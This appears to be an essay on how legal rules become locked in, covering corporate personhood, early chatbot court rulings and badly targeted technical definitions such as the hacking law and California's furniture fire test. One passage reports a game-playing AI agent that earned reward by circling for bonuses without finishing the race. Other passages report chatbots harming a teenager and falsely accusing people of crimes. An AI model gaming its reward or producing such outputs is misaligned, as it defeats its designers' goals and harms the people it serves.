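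Corporations would probably have won some protection for their property whatever Davis had printed. But without his headnote, the Court might have had to explain how far that protection went. Field had based it on the property of the people behind the company, which gives little guidance on whether a company can have a religion. In 2013 two federal appeals courts answered that question in opposite ways on nearly identical facts, and their eleven judges wrote eight opinions.

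The headnote does not account for every right that corporations have since won. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a corporation's political speech. That amendment limits Congress and does not restrict freedom of speech to "persons". The Fourteenth Amendment matters when a company challenges a state law, because the First Amendment applies to the states through it.

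### Attempts to reopen the question

Justice Hugo Black tried to reverse the doctrine in 1938, when the Supreme Court struck down a California tax on an out-of-state insurer in *Connecticut General Life Insurance v. Johnson*. Dissenting alone, he argued that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment did not include corporations. He pointed out that in the amendment's first fifty years, more than half of the Supreme Court cases applying it involved claims by corporations, while fewer than one in 200 invoked it to protect Black people.

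Justice William Douglas, joined by Black, dissented on the same ground in *Wheeling Steel v. Glander* (1949). He objected that the Court had given no reasons in 1886 for a conclusion that was far from obvious.

Harkins finds a weakness in the dissenters' reading of the text. If "persons" in the amendment means only the freed slaves it was meant to help, the amendment protects only one race, and Congress and the states would hardly have agreed to that in the 1860s. Field had used this argument in 1882. But it does not refute a simpler version of the dissenters' case, in which "person" means any human being.

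The 1949 case shows more directly why they failed. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the majority opinion, added a separate note explaining why he had assumed that the amendment covered corporations. Ohio, whose tax was at issue, had not disputed this, and the Court had consistently held since 1886 that corporations were covered. Jackson cited *Santa Clara*, at the page with Waite's remark, and *Beckwith*. A state defending a tax has little reason to dispute the point, since it can hope to win on narrower grounds without asking the justices to overturn decades of their own decisions.

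The Court had addressed the status of headnotes long before, in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). A lawyer in that case had relied on another of Davis's headnotes, which misstated the decision it summarized. The Court replied that headnotes are "not the work of the Court" and cannot be relied on to show what it decided. They only give the reporter's understanding of a decision, for the convenience of lawyers.

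That principle would have been a good reason not to rely on the *Santa Clara* headnote in 1887. By 1906 nobody needed the headnote, because the same statement appeared in the justices' own opinions. Reclaim Democracy!, which campaigns against corporate constitutional rights, accepts that the lack of a ruling in 1886 "lost its legal significance" once the justices cited the case. *Detroit Timber* did not affect Waite's remark either, because Davis had printed it separately.

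### Why the doctrine is hard to change

Lawyers had argued the question at length before 1886, and Field had written two detailed opinions on it. The Supreme Court could have accepted, narrowed or rejected these arguments, but it adopted the answer without examining it. Later judges could have learned from Harlan's opinion, or from Field's complaint, that the Court had not ruled on the question. So the failure to explain the rule was an avoidable mistake, even if the rule itself was reasonable. Most later courts copied the conclusion, and the Missouri court that checked it agreed with it.

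Reversing the doctrine now would seriously harm people who had no part in the original decision. Businesses have bought property and made contracts on the assumption that a state cannot take their assets without due process. Newspapers and charities are often corporations too. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to protect a newspaper publisher against a Louisiana tax. Courts would have to work out which of these protections survived. States would gain freedom to tax and regulate, but they have had little success in limiting the doctrine and seldom ask the Court to abandon it.

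Five justices could overrule the doctrine in a suitable case, or a constitutional amendment could override it. Black and Douglas never got more than two votes for overruling it. In 2009, during argument in *Citizens United*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that the Court might have erred in treating corporations as persons, but the Court decided the case on other grounds. The justices can also adjust the results without overruling anything. In *Bellotti* the Court asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have the same speech rights as people. This approach lets the Court extend or limit corporate rights one case at a time, which removes much of the pressure to revisit the 1886 case.

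## How judges come to repeat earlier wording, and the first rulings on AI

The judges who relied on Chief Justice Waite's remark about corporations worked in a legal system that encourages repetition. In common law countries, including the United States and Ireland, judges make much of the law by deciding cases and following precedent. American courts have begun to make law this way for AI chatbots. In 2025 and 2026, trial judges in Georgia, Florida and Delaware issued early rulings in cases about whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech and when people can sue its maker for harm.

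### Why the order of cases matters

Precedent makes the common law path dependent almost by definition, because a judge may have to apply a different rule from the one they would choose if the question were new. *Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway, 2001) distinguishes three forms of path dependence, from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

The economic form of lock-in is increasing returns, which Arthur modeled in competing technologies. In court, each decision that follows a rule makes the next decision more likely to follow it.

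The evolutionary form comes from biology. A species evolves by modifying the body it already has, and some biologists believe that long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change. Judges likewise adapt existing doctrines to new problems. Hathaway expects opportunities for major change to be brief and infrequent. She expects them mainly when a new legal issue arises or something suddenly upsets the existing rule. Chatbots have created such an opportunity.

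The third form, sequencing, concerns the order in which a group considers its options. Suppose three judges must choose among rules A, B and C, but each case presents only two of them. The first judge prefers A to B and B to C. The second prefers B to C and C to A. The third prefers C to A and A to B. By two votes to one, the court would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

If the first case presents A and B, A wins and precedent rules out B. When a later case presents A and C, C wins. If the first case had presented B and C instead, B would have won and later lost to A. The same three judges, with the same views, can end up with any of the three rules.

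In this example, the first case matters because it eliminates B, which would have beaten C. The order of the cases affects the result only because the majority's preferences run in a circle. If one rule could beat each of the others in a direct vote, the court would reach it whatever the order. Courts can also reopen a question by overruling themselves, though Black and Douglas's failure to reopen corporate personhood suggests that such attempts seldom succeed.

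*The Path Dependence of the Law*, an essay on Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law*, notes that precedent also restrains judges' personal preferences and lets people predict the legal consequences of what they do. But judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify the result, so they may not notice that conditions have changed. According to Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, how far a rule can change depends largely on how many other parts of the law rely on it.

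### A field experiment on Irish judges

Researchers have tested whether a summary can change what judges cite, though no experiment can isolate the effect of Davis's headnote in the 1880s. In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) had law students write more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. They published a randomly chosen half and kept the rest offline as a control group. Ireland suited the experiment because Wikipedia had very few articles on its Supreme Court's decisions.

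They then compared how citations to the two groups of cases changed, a method MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* describes as taking two differences. Suppose citations to the cases with published articles rise from 100 to 130, while citations to the others rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the articles is 20 citations, because the other 10 would probably have come anyway.

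Publishing an article about a case increased citations to it by more than 20 percent. The effect was strongest when the case supported the judge's argument.

The increase came from the High Court, which hears major cases at first instance. MIT News reports that it was mostly absent in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The researchers suspect that busier judges and clerks have more use for a convenient summary. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary anyone's workload, and the courts differ in other ways. For example, appellate judges may know the Supreme Court's decisions better.

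The researchers also compared the language of later judgments with that of the articles. An article and a judgment about the same case will share some wording even if the judge never read the article, because both draw on the original decision. The researchers could account for this overlap by using the unpublished articles, which judges could not have read. *User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, concluded that the published articles had influenced the wording of judgments as well as the choice of precedents.

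This is strong evidence that a summary with no official standing can affect what judges write. The random assignment matters because important cases might otherwise have attracted both more articles and more citations. But the experiment cannot show whether the articles were read by a judge, a clerk, or a lawyer whose written argument the judge then followed.

It also does not show whether any case came out differently. Judges may have decided first and then looked for a precedent to support the result, which would fit the larger effect for supportive citations. The researchers did not plant errors in the articles to see whether judges would repeat them, so the study provides little evidence of how often courts would catch a mistake like the one in Davis's headnote.

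### A rule that never settled down

If precedent usually locked rules in, courts that repeatedly decided the same question should settle on an answer. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested this on the economic loss rule, using 461 state appellate decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005.

The economic loss rule limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. Suppose a contractor builds a faulty foundation that lowers a building's value by $100,000 but injures nobody and damages nothing else. Under the rule, the owner can sue for breach of contract but not for negligence. An owner who bought the building later may have no contract with the contractor, and so may have no claim. If the building collapses and injures a visitor, the rule does not prevent the visitor from suing for negligence.

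Supporters consider the rule efficient because the parties to a construction project can agree in advance who will bear a financial risk and adjust the price. The study therefore also tested whether the common law tends toward efficient rules, a theory that Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had long argued for and helped make famous.

The law did not converge on a stable rule and developed differently in different states. Niblett and his coauthors found that it responded to the claims plaintiffs chose to bring, the parties' relative economic power, and federal decisions that state courts had no duty to follow.

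The differences between states are compatible with path dependence, since states that start with different cases may develop different rules. They could also reflect differences in construction markets or judges' opinions. The rules' failure to settle is harder to reconcile with lock-in, because precedent in these states did not stop judges from changing direction or adding exceptions.

But the study covers only one rule in one industry. The 461 decisions average about nine per state over 36 years, or one every four years, so appellate courts had regular opportunities to revise the rule. No national court could impose a single answer, because each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. The constitutional rights of corporations, by contrast, depended on a single court, the Supreme Court, which seldom reopened the question.

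Studies of citations also suggest that precedents lose influence with age. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *Legal Precedent* (1976), treated past decisions as a stock of capital that depreciates as conditions change, and used citations to estimate how fast. Ryan Black and James Spriggs, in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2013), found that courts cite Supreme Court decisions much less often as the decisions age. If citations to a decision fell by 5 percent a year, the annual number would halve in under 14 years.

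But a decision can lose its influence while the rule it announced survives. After 1888, a judge could cite *Pembina* instead of *Santa Clara* for the proposition that corporations are persons. Landes and Posner also recognized that a very effective precedent, which they called a superprecedent, may attract few citations because it leaves people nothing to litigate. Falling citations are therefore good evidence that lawyers are turning to newer cases, but weaker evidence that the law is open to change.

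### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known early ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to artificial characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product.

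The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any exchange of evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred all the claims, because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Garcia replied that the company could not rely on its users' rights and that the output was not speech. Conway agreed with the company that it could rely on those rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for its customers' rights.

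On the second point, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and she added "at this stage" in the heading above her analysis. The defendants had compared chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She objected that they had not explained how chatbots resembled either, or why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot) are speech.

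Conway found some guidance in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. This gave Conway a reason for caution, but Barrett left the question open, wrote only for herself, and was discussing moderation rather than conversation.

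Conway was more definite about product liability. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included that the app lacked age checks and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. The chatbots' remarks about suicide were content, but she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

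Her authorities on that point were not strong. One was a Florida trial court's decision, in a suit over a car crash, that the Lyft app was a product. Another was a recommendation, in a case against the dating app Grindr, that no judge had adopted before the parties ended the case. Conway disclosed this in a footnote, which later readers may leave out. Because product liability is state law, a contrary ruling by the Florida Supreme Court would displace hers.

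In a different footnote, Conway wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it, citing an appeals court decision about a talking cat. The company had relied on its users' rights, not the chatbot's. Nothing in the case depended on the footnote, so it is dictum, like Field's statements about corporations.

### How others restated the ruling

The court had declined to decide whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, but others soon reported that it had decided they are not. The day after the ruling, *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (Mealey's, 2025) summarized it as an opinion that the chatbot's "outputs are not protected speech". A day later, the law firm Akin Gump headed its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

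The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to represent Garcia, wrote that the outputs are not protected speech because "they lack the human intention required for expression". Barrett's question gives that argument some support. But Conway had agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia's lawyers proposed was part of a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, not for words.

Other writers reported the ruling's limits. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article, notes that Garcia "expressly reserved" the question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, says the court "punted", then argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

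The product ruling has gained influence too. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, treats it as confirming that courts are extending design-based analysis from social media to AI systems. The ruling came from one trial judge on a motion to dismiss, so it is weak evidence of what courts in general are doing.

These restatements matter because nobody is likely to correct the original ruling. The free speech group FIRE, which criticizes Conway's analysis as cursory, explains that a federal defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In July 2025 the court refused the company permission to appeal early, and the parties later settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

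The ruling also has little formal force. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district, though they can cite whatever they find persuasive in it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the speech question by July 2026. By then, *Garcia* had been followed by confident summaries, but not by a line of judicial decisions like the one that followed *Santa Clara*.

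The facts of the case may have influenced the result, as Hathaway's account would predict. The first major case concerned a child's death, and a company was using the First Amendment to avoid a trial. If the first case had challenged a state law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor, a judge would probably have been much more willing to call their output speech. Whether AI output counts as protected speech also affects regulation. Quartz warns that if it does, safety laws that limit it could face the highest level of constitutional scrutiny.

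*The Listener's First Amendment* proposes starting with the audience instead, since the Constitution has protected the right to receive information for half a century. On that view, it matters less whether anyone meant what the chatbot wrote. Columbia Journalism Review favors the opposing view, that a language model assembles likely sequences of words without intending to communicate anything. The court in *Garcia* accepted that the company can assert its users' rights and then asked whether the output is expressive, without choosing between these positions.

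### Two defamation suits

Two days before the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Dinçer (2025) reviewed in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* for the Tech Justice Law Project. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and never published it.

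The judge gave several reasons for ending the case without a trial. Given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damages. On fault, the judge applied the actual malice standard, which requires a public figure to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

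That standard comes from the First Amendment. *The Listener's First Amendment* observes that a court applying it has effectively treated the output as capable of defaming someone, though the judge in *Walters* never addressed whether it was speech. So within three days, two courts, neither bound by the other, had handled the issue differently. One gave an AI company the benefit of a free speech rule without asking whether the output was speech, and the other asked but declined to answer.

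*Walters* is also an awkward first case for chatbot defamation, because the only reader did not believe the statement and Walters lost on several grounds. The ruling offers little help to a judge hearing a claim from someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's statement.

In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go forward. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents. She left the questions specific to AI for later.

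One of these questions is how to prove actual malice when a machine wrote the statement. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and that he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles out the theory as a novel way to prove actual malice.

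Adams wrote only that it was too early to "discount the possibility" that a chatbot can report reliably on its own programming. The theory looks weak, because a system that invents crimes can also invent an explanation for doing so. But a lawyer in a later case could easily quote her sentence as support for admitting such a confession, and leave out that she was assuming the complaint to be true.

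### Rulings still to come

A headline that a case "can proceed" may hide how little the judge has decided. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother. According to Courthouse News, the five-page ruling addressed only whether the federal case should wait for a similar one in state court. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

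OpenAI is now contesting both points in Florida, where three suits concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT cannot be a product and the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The judge can consult *Garcia* but need not follow it, and OpenAI can try to supply the explanation that Conway found missing.

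An appellate ruling would carry more weight. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, the law against hacking treats a person as the one who gained access. Techdirt notes that it is still difficult to identify which person. Federal trial judges in nine states must generally follow the Ninth Circuit's published opinions, but a judge who finds *Garcia* unconvincing can explain why and decide differently.

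## Technical definitions and tests written into law: digital tape, computer fraud and furniture foam

A judge can decline to follow an early ruling like *Garcia*, but has much less freedom when a legislature has fixed the wording of a definition. Three American rules from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s relied on technical wording or tests that turned out to serve their purpose badly. California replaced its fire test for furniture after 38 years, and the Supreme Court narrowed a key phrase in the federal law against hacking after 35. Congress has not repaired a 1992 law on home recording, which no longer brings in royalties.

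### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. The article borrows the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would have to finish the race to score well. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, even though it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

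Like the researchers, lawmakers use proxies because the real goal is hard to measure. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. An imperfect proxy can therefore be the best rule available, and defenders of compute thresholds use this argument.

A rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it ought to cover. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule's purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because many vehicles don't burn diesel. If its purpose is to keep out loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry in speakers.

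In 2011, Nevada became the first state to regulate driverless cars, but its law was overinclusive. The definition of an autonomous vehicle covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was underinclusive. It banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a missile that would enter an orbital path and strike before completing a full orbit. In 1979, the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered such missiles.

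### The Audio Home Recording Act

In the mid-1980s, electronics companies began selling digital music recorders in the United States. Unlike analog cassettes, which added hiss with each round of copying, the digital recorders could make copies of copies with almost no loss of quality, so record companies expected to lose sales. Manufacturers worried about copyright suits because the Supreme Court had approved home taping of television programs in 1984 but had not ruled on music.

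The D.C. Circuit's *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.* (2020) recounts how the two industries settled their dispute in 1991. Congress turned the settlement into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. In return, they and their customers gained immunity from lawsuits over noncommercial home copying.

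The royalties and copy controls apply only to a "digital audio recording device", which Congress defined in stages:

- The main purpose of the device's recording function must be to make digital copies of a "digital musical recording".
- A digital musical recording must be an object, such as a compact disc, that contains only sounds and material incidental to them.
- An object that contains other computer programs does not qualify.

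Digital tapes and compact discs met these conditions, but computer hard drives did not, because they hold programs. An earlier draft used "phonorecord", a broad term in copyright law for an object in which sounds are fixed. Congress replaced the term after consulting the computer and telecommunications industries, because it might have covered technology that nobody meant to regulate.

Digital tape never became common in American homes. By 1998 people were storing music on their computers, and Diamond Multimedia was selling the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music. Owners loaded it from a personal computer through a cable. The record companies sued because Diamond paid no royalties and the Rio had no copy controls.

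In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc.* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the act did not cover the Rio because the player copied music from a hard drive, which did not count as a digital musical recording. The trial judge had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the act, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court conceded that this might be true but said the act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

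*The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats the case as a failure of humility. Congress bet on one technology that few people had bought, and "bizarrely" left out computers. The article suggests that under a more flexible definition, the makers of the Rio and later the iPod might have paid royalties.

The court records help explain the exclusion. Diamond told the Ninth Circuit that the computer industry would have fought the bill vigorously without it, and submitted a sworn statement from someone who had taken part in the negotiations. Diamond had an interest in saying so, but the Senate report also describes the change of wording as a response to that industry. If this account is right, the realistic alternative to the 1992 definition may have been no law at all. People had argued about the definition at length, but they failed to foresee that the equipment it excluded would become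 the main way to copy music.

It is also uncertain which purpose the definition should have served. The article takes it to be preventing serial copying, but the Ninth Circuit thought the main purpose was to protect personal copying, and concluded that the Rio was entirely consistent with that purpose. A law that settles a dispute between industries has several purposes, so a definition that fails one may serve another well.

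Musicians and record companies tried again in 2014, suing carmakers and their suppliers over stereos that copied compact discs to a hard drive in the car. This time the music came from a disc that clearly qualified as a digital musical recording, so the dispute was over whether the copy had to qualify too. The D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that it did, because the act refers to a copy made from "another" digital musical recording. The car's hard drive did not qualify because it also held maps and software for the climate display.

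The musicians' group argued that "another" was left over from an early draft, where it came before "phonorecord" and did no harm. When a narrower term replaced "phonorecord", the group said, Congress did not notice that the effect of "another" had changed. The court accepted that Congress had probably overlooked a different phrase, which the new wording made redundant, but it would not ignore a word that changed the result. It acknowledged that technology might have made the 1992 compromise less attractive to the music industry, and told the group to take its arguments to Congress.

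The act still brought in about $3.7 million in royalties for 2001, after the Rio ruling, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*. But in March 2017 the Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the royalties collected during 2016 would not cover the cost of managing and distributing them. The Library of Congress' *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* (2024) shows receipts of $4,000 in fiscal year 2022 and none in 2023, and the following year's accounts again show none. Yet the Copyright Office was still amending its reporting rules for digital audio recorders in December 2024, as Justia's *Copyright Office 2024* (2024) records.

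### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The record companies lost because a definition covered too little, whereas the federal law against hacking covered too much. Congress passed its first computer-crime law in 1984, after a series of well-publicized break-ins, and followed it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act punishes anyone who obtains information by using a computer without authorization, or who "exceeds authorized access". That phrase covers people who are allowed to use a computer but obtain information on it that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

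This part of the act originally protected only certain financial information. Congress later extended it to all information on any computer connected to the internet, so the 1986 definition came to apply to office email and social media.

Under a broad reading of the act, people exceed their authorized access whenever they break the owner's rules about what a computer may be used for, so an employer's handbook or a website's terms of service would determine what counts as a federal crime. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that, read literally, the act would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans every week for things like looking at social media at work. Most of them were in no real danger of prosecution, but prosecutors did charge several people for breaking a website's terms or using an employer's network for personal reasons.

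Appeals courts disagreed about the phrase for two decades. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) lists eight of their rulings. The First Circuit took a broad view in 2001, the Seventh in 2006, and the Fifth and Eleventh in 2010. The Fourth and Ninth took a narrow view in 2012, followed by the Second in 2015 and the Sixth in 2020. By then, an employee who misused a work database could be committing a federal crime in Georgia but not in California.

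Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a license plate, supposedly to learn whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own password, though he knew his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

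Van Buren's appeal turned largely on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to refer to any circumstances in which the employer had forbidden the person to obtain the information. On that view, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, but commit a crime by opening the same file to help with an application to a competitor. Van Buren took "so" to refer only to the method the definition had just mentioned, using a computer that one is allowed to use. On his reading, an employee commits a crime by opening a folder that is off limits to them, but not by opening a permitted folder for a forbidden purpose.

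In June 2021 the Supreme Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. It added that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It also noted that the 1984 law had expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and that Congress had since removed any mention of purpose.

The correction came 35 years after Congress wrote the definition, about 20 years after the earliest of the broad rulings on the Court's list, and nine years after the first two narrow ones. The deleted wording about purpose had been on the record since the 1980s, so the argument for the narrow reading could have been made at any time. Congress amended the act several times in those years, most recently in 2020, without settling the question. The Supreme Court had also declined earlier chances to resolve the disagreement, according to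 Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*.

The correction is also incomplete. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put information off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. Ohm expects lower courts to reject almost all cases based on terms of service, but thinks a letter telling a particular person to stay out might count, and argues that it should. Narrowing the act also excluded serious wrongdoing along with minor misuse. It no longer covers a police officer who sells information from a government database, or an employee who reads the news at work, if they were allowed to use the system.

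### California's fire test for furniture foam

The recording and hacking laws used words as proxies, while California's furniture fire standard used a laboratory test. In 1972 the state passed a law requiring a consumer agency to set fire standards for upholstered furniture, according to the *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013) from that agency, the Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation. The resulting standard, Technical Bulletin 117, took effect in 1975 and required the foam inside furniture to pass an open-flame test.

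The Bureau's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018), written for a later amendment, notes that its standards set a level of performance, which manufacturers may reach however they like, and have never prescribed flame retardants or any particular material. In practice, manufacturers added flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. A rule that leaves an industry free to choose its methods can still determine which one it uses, if one method is the obvious way to pass.

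The test also affected furniture sold outside California. Suppose a company sells 100,000 sofas a year, 12,000 of them in California, and treated foam adds $3 to the cost of each. Treating the other 88,000 as well costs $264,000. If buying, storing and shipping two kinds of foam would cost more than that, treating every sofa is cheaper. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, say the rule effectively became a national standard and caused significant harm to health that people understood only later. Buyers in other states, who had no say in the test, also got the chemicals.

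Concern about the chemicals grew slowly. In 2011 California added TDCPP, a flame retardant, to its Proposition 65 list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm (Chemical Insights, 2022). One part of the state government was then warning people about a flame retardant while another was enforcing a test that encouraged manufacturers to use such chemicals.

Critics also questioned whether the test prevented fires. Their main objection, according to the trade magazine Nonwovens Industry, was that the test exposed the foam to the flame, although in most furniture fires the fabric ignites first. If so, the test could reject untreated foam in a sofa whose cover would have resisted a cigarette, and accept treated foam under a cover that would not. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, argues in *California Technical Bulletin 117* that the standard did little for fire safety,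 and credits smoke detectors and changes to cigarettes instead. Those changes happened over the same decades as the test, so their effects are hard to separate from the test's. The objection about fabric is stronger because it doesn't depend on explaining the trend in fires.

In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* published a series on the health hazards of flame retardants that was especially critical of California's standard. That June, Governor Jerry Brown told the Bureau to review the standard in order to reduce the use of toxic retardants. The Bureau published a draft on February 8, 2013, and held a hearing in March. Its *Technical Bulletin 117-2013* (2013) replaced the open-flame test with a smolder test, which checks how furniture materials respond to something like a burning cigarette. The California Code of Regulations exempts filling and fabric made before January 1, 2015, which gave manufacturers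 time to adapt.

The change took about two and a half years from the governor's instruction, after the flame test had been in force for 37 years. The idea behind the new test dated from at least May 1987, when a Bureau study compared small-scale smolder tests with full-scale cigarette tests. The Bureau added that study to its file in 2013. The study does not prove that officials in 1987 knew the flame test was failing, but it shows that the agency with the power to change the standard was studying another kind of test a quarter of a century before the change.

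The Vinyl Institute (2014), an industry group, called the reasons for the change false and objected that foam no longer had to pass any open-flame test. The objection has some merit, since candles and lighters also start fires. The label California now requires, which Compliance Gate's *California Technical Bulletin 117-2013 (TB 117-2013)* reproduces, includes a warning to take care near open flames. It also states that manufacturers can meet the fire safety requirements without adding flame retardants, and that the state knows or strongly suspects that many of these chemicals harm health.

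The new standard let manufacturers build their products to pass a different test, which removed the main reason for using the chemicals. It did not ban them, but a 2014 law required manufacturers to disclose on the label whether they had added any.

California's furniture test is the closest historical parallel here to the tests that companies now run on AI models. If a law or a customer requires a particular score, developers will look for the cheapest way to reach it, and they may use that method in every model they sell. People the requirement doesn't cover will then live with the side effects, as furniture buyers outside California did.

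### Why Congress left one rule alone

Technical Bulletin 117 was the easiest of the three rules to change because an agency had written it. Dickinson and Frazier use it to illustrate how "sticky" statutes spread, but the 1972 statute had only told the Bureau to set standards. Once the governor wanted a different test, the Bureau could draft one in eight months without a vote in the legislature. The power to revise was not enough by itself, since the Bureau had held it since the 1970s and acted only after newspaper articles had made the test a political problem for the governor.

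The computer fraud law went unrepaired until the courts acted, and they could repair it only because its wording allowed more than one reading. The justices in *Van Buren* and the judges in the car stereo case used much the same method, a close reading of one small word, but "so" allowed a narrower law while "another" did not allow a wider one. Dickinson and Frazier prefer courts to early statutes because judges adapt general principles to new facts as cases arise, though they have in mind judge-made law, which gives courts more freedom than a statute does. Two decades of conflicting rulings on a single phrase in the computer fraud law also suggest that waiting for the right case can be slow.

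It also mattered whom the error harmed. A rule that covers too much creates defendants, and people facing prison have strong reason to appeal. A rule that covers too little benefits the people it misses, so makers of music players and car stereos had no complaint about the 1992 definition, and their customers paid no royalties. The music industry bore the loss, and its remaining option was to persuade Congress to reopen a bargain that the electronics and computer industries preferred to keep.

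Legislatures do not always quickly fix a rule that covers too much, either. Nevada's lawmakers acted promptly because their mistake threatened to keep most new cars off the road. Congress felt less pressure over computer fraud, probably because prosecutors charged few of the people the act seemed to cover.

Whether the Audio Home Recording Act is locked in depends on whether a better version was ever available. The music industry wanted a different version and twice failed to get it from the courts. But a royalty on every device that can store a song would have raised prices for people who never copied music illegally, so Congress may have been right to leave the act as it was. It was easier to argue for changing the furniture test, because the state had concluded that manufacturers could make safe furniture without the chemicals.

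## The American compute threshold of 10^26 operations

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy, like California's flame test for furniture, but it is only three years old. It appeared as an example in a research paper in July 2023 and entered federal policy that October. That policy lasted less than 15 months, but the threshold is now in state law in California, New York and Illinois.

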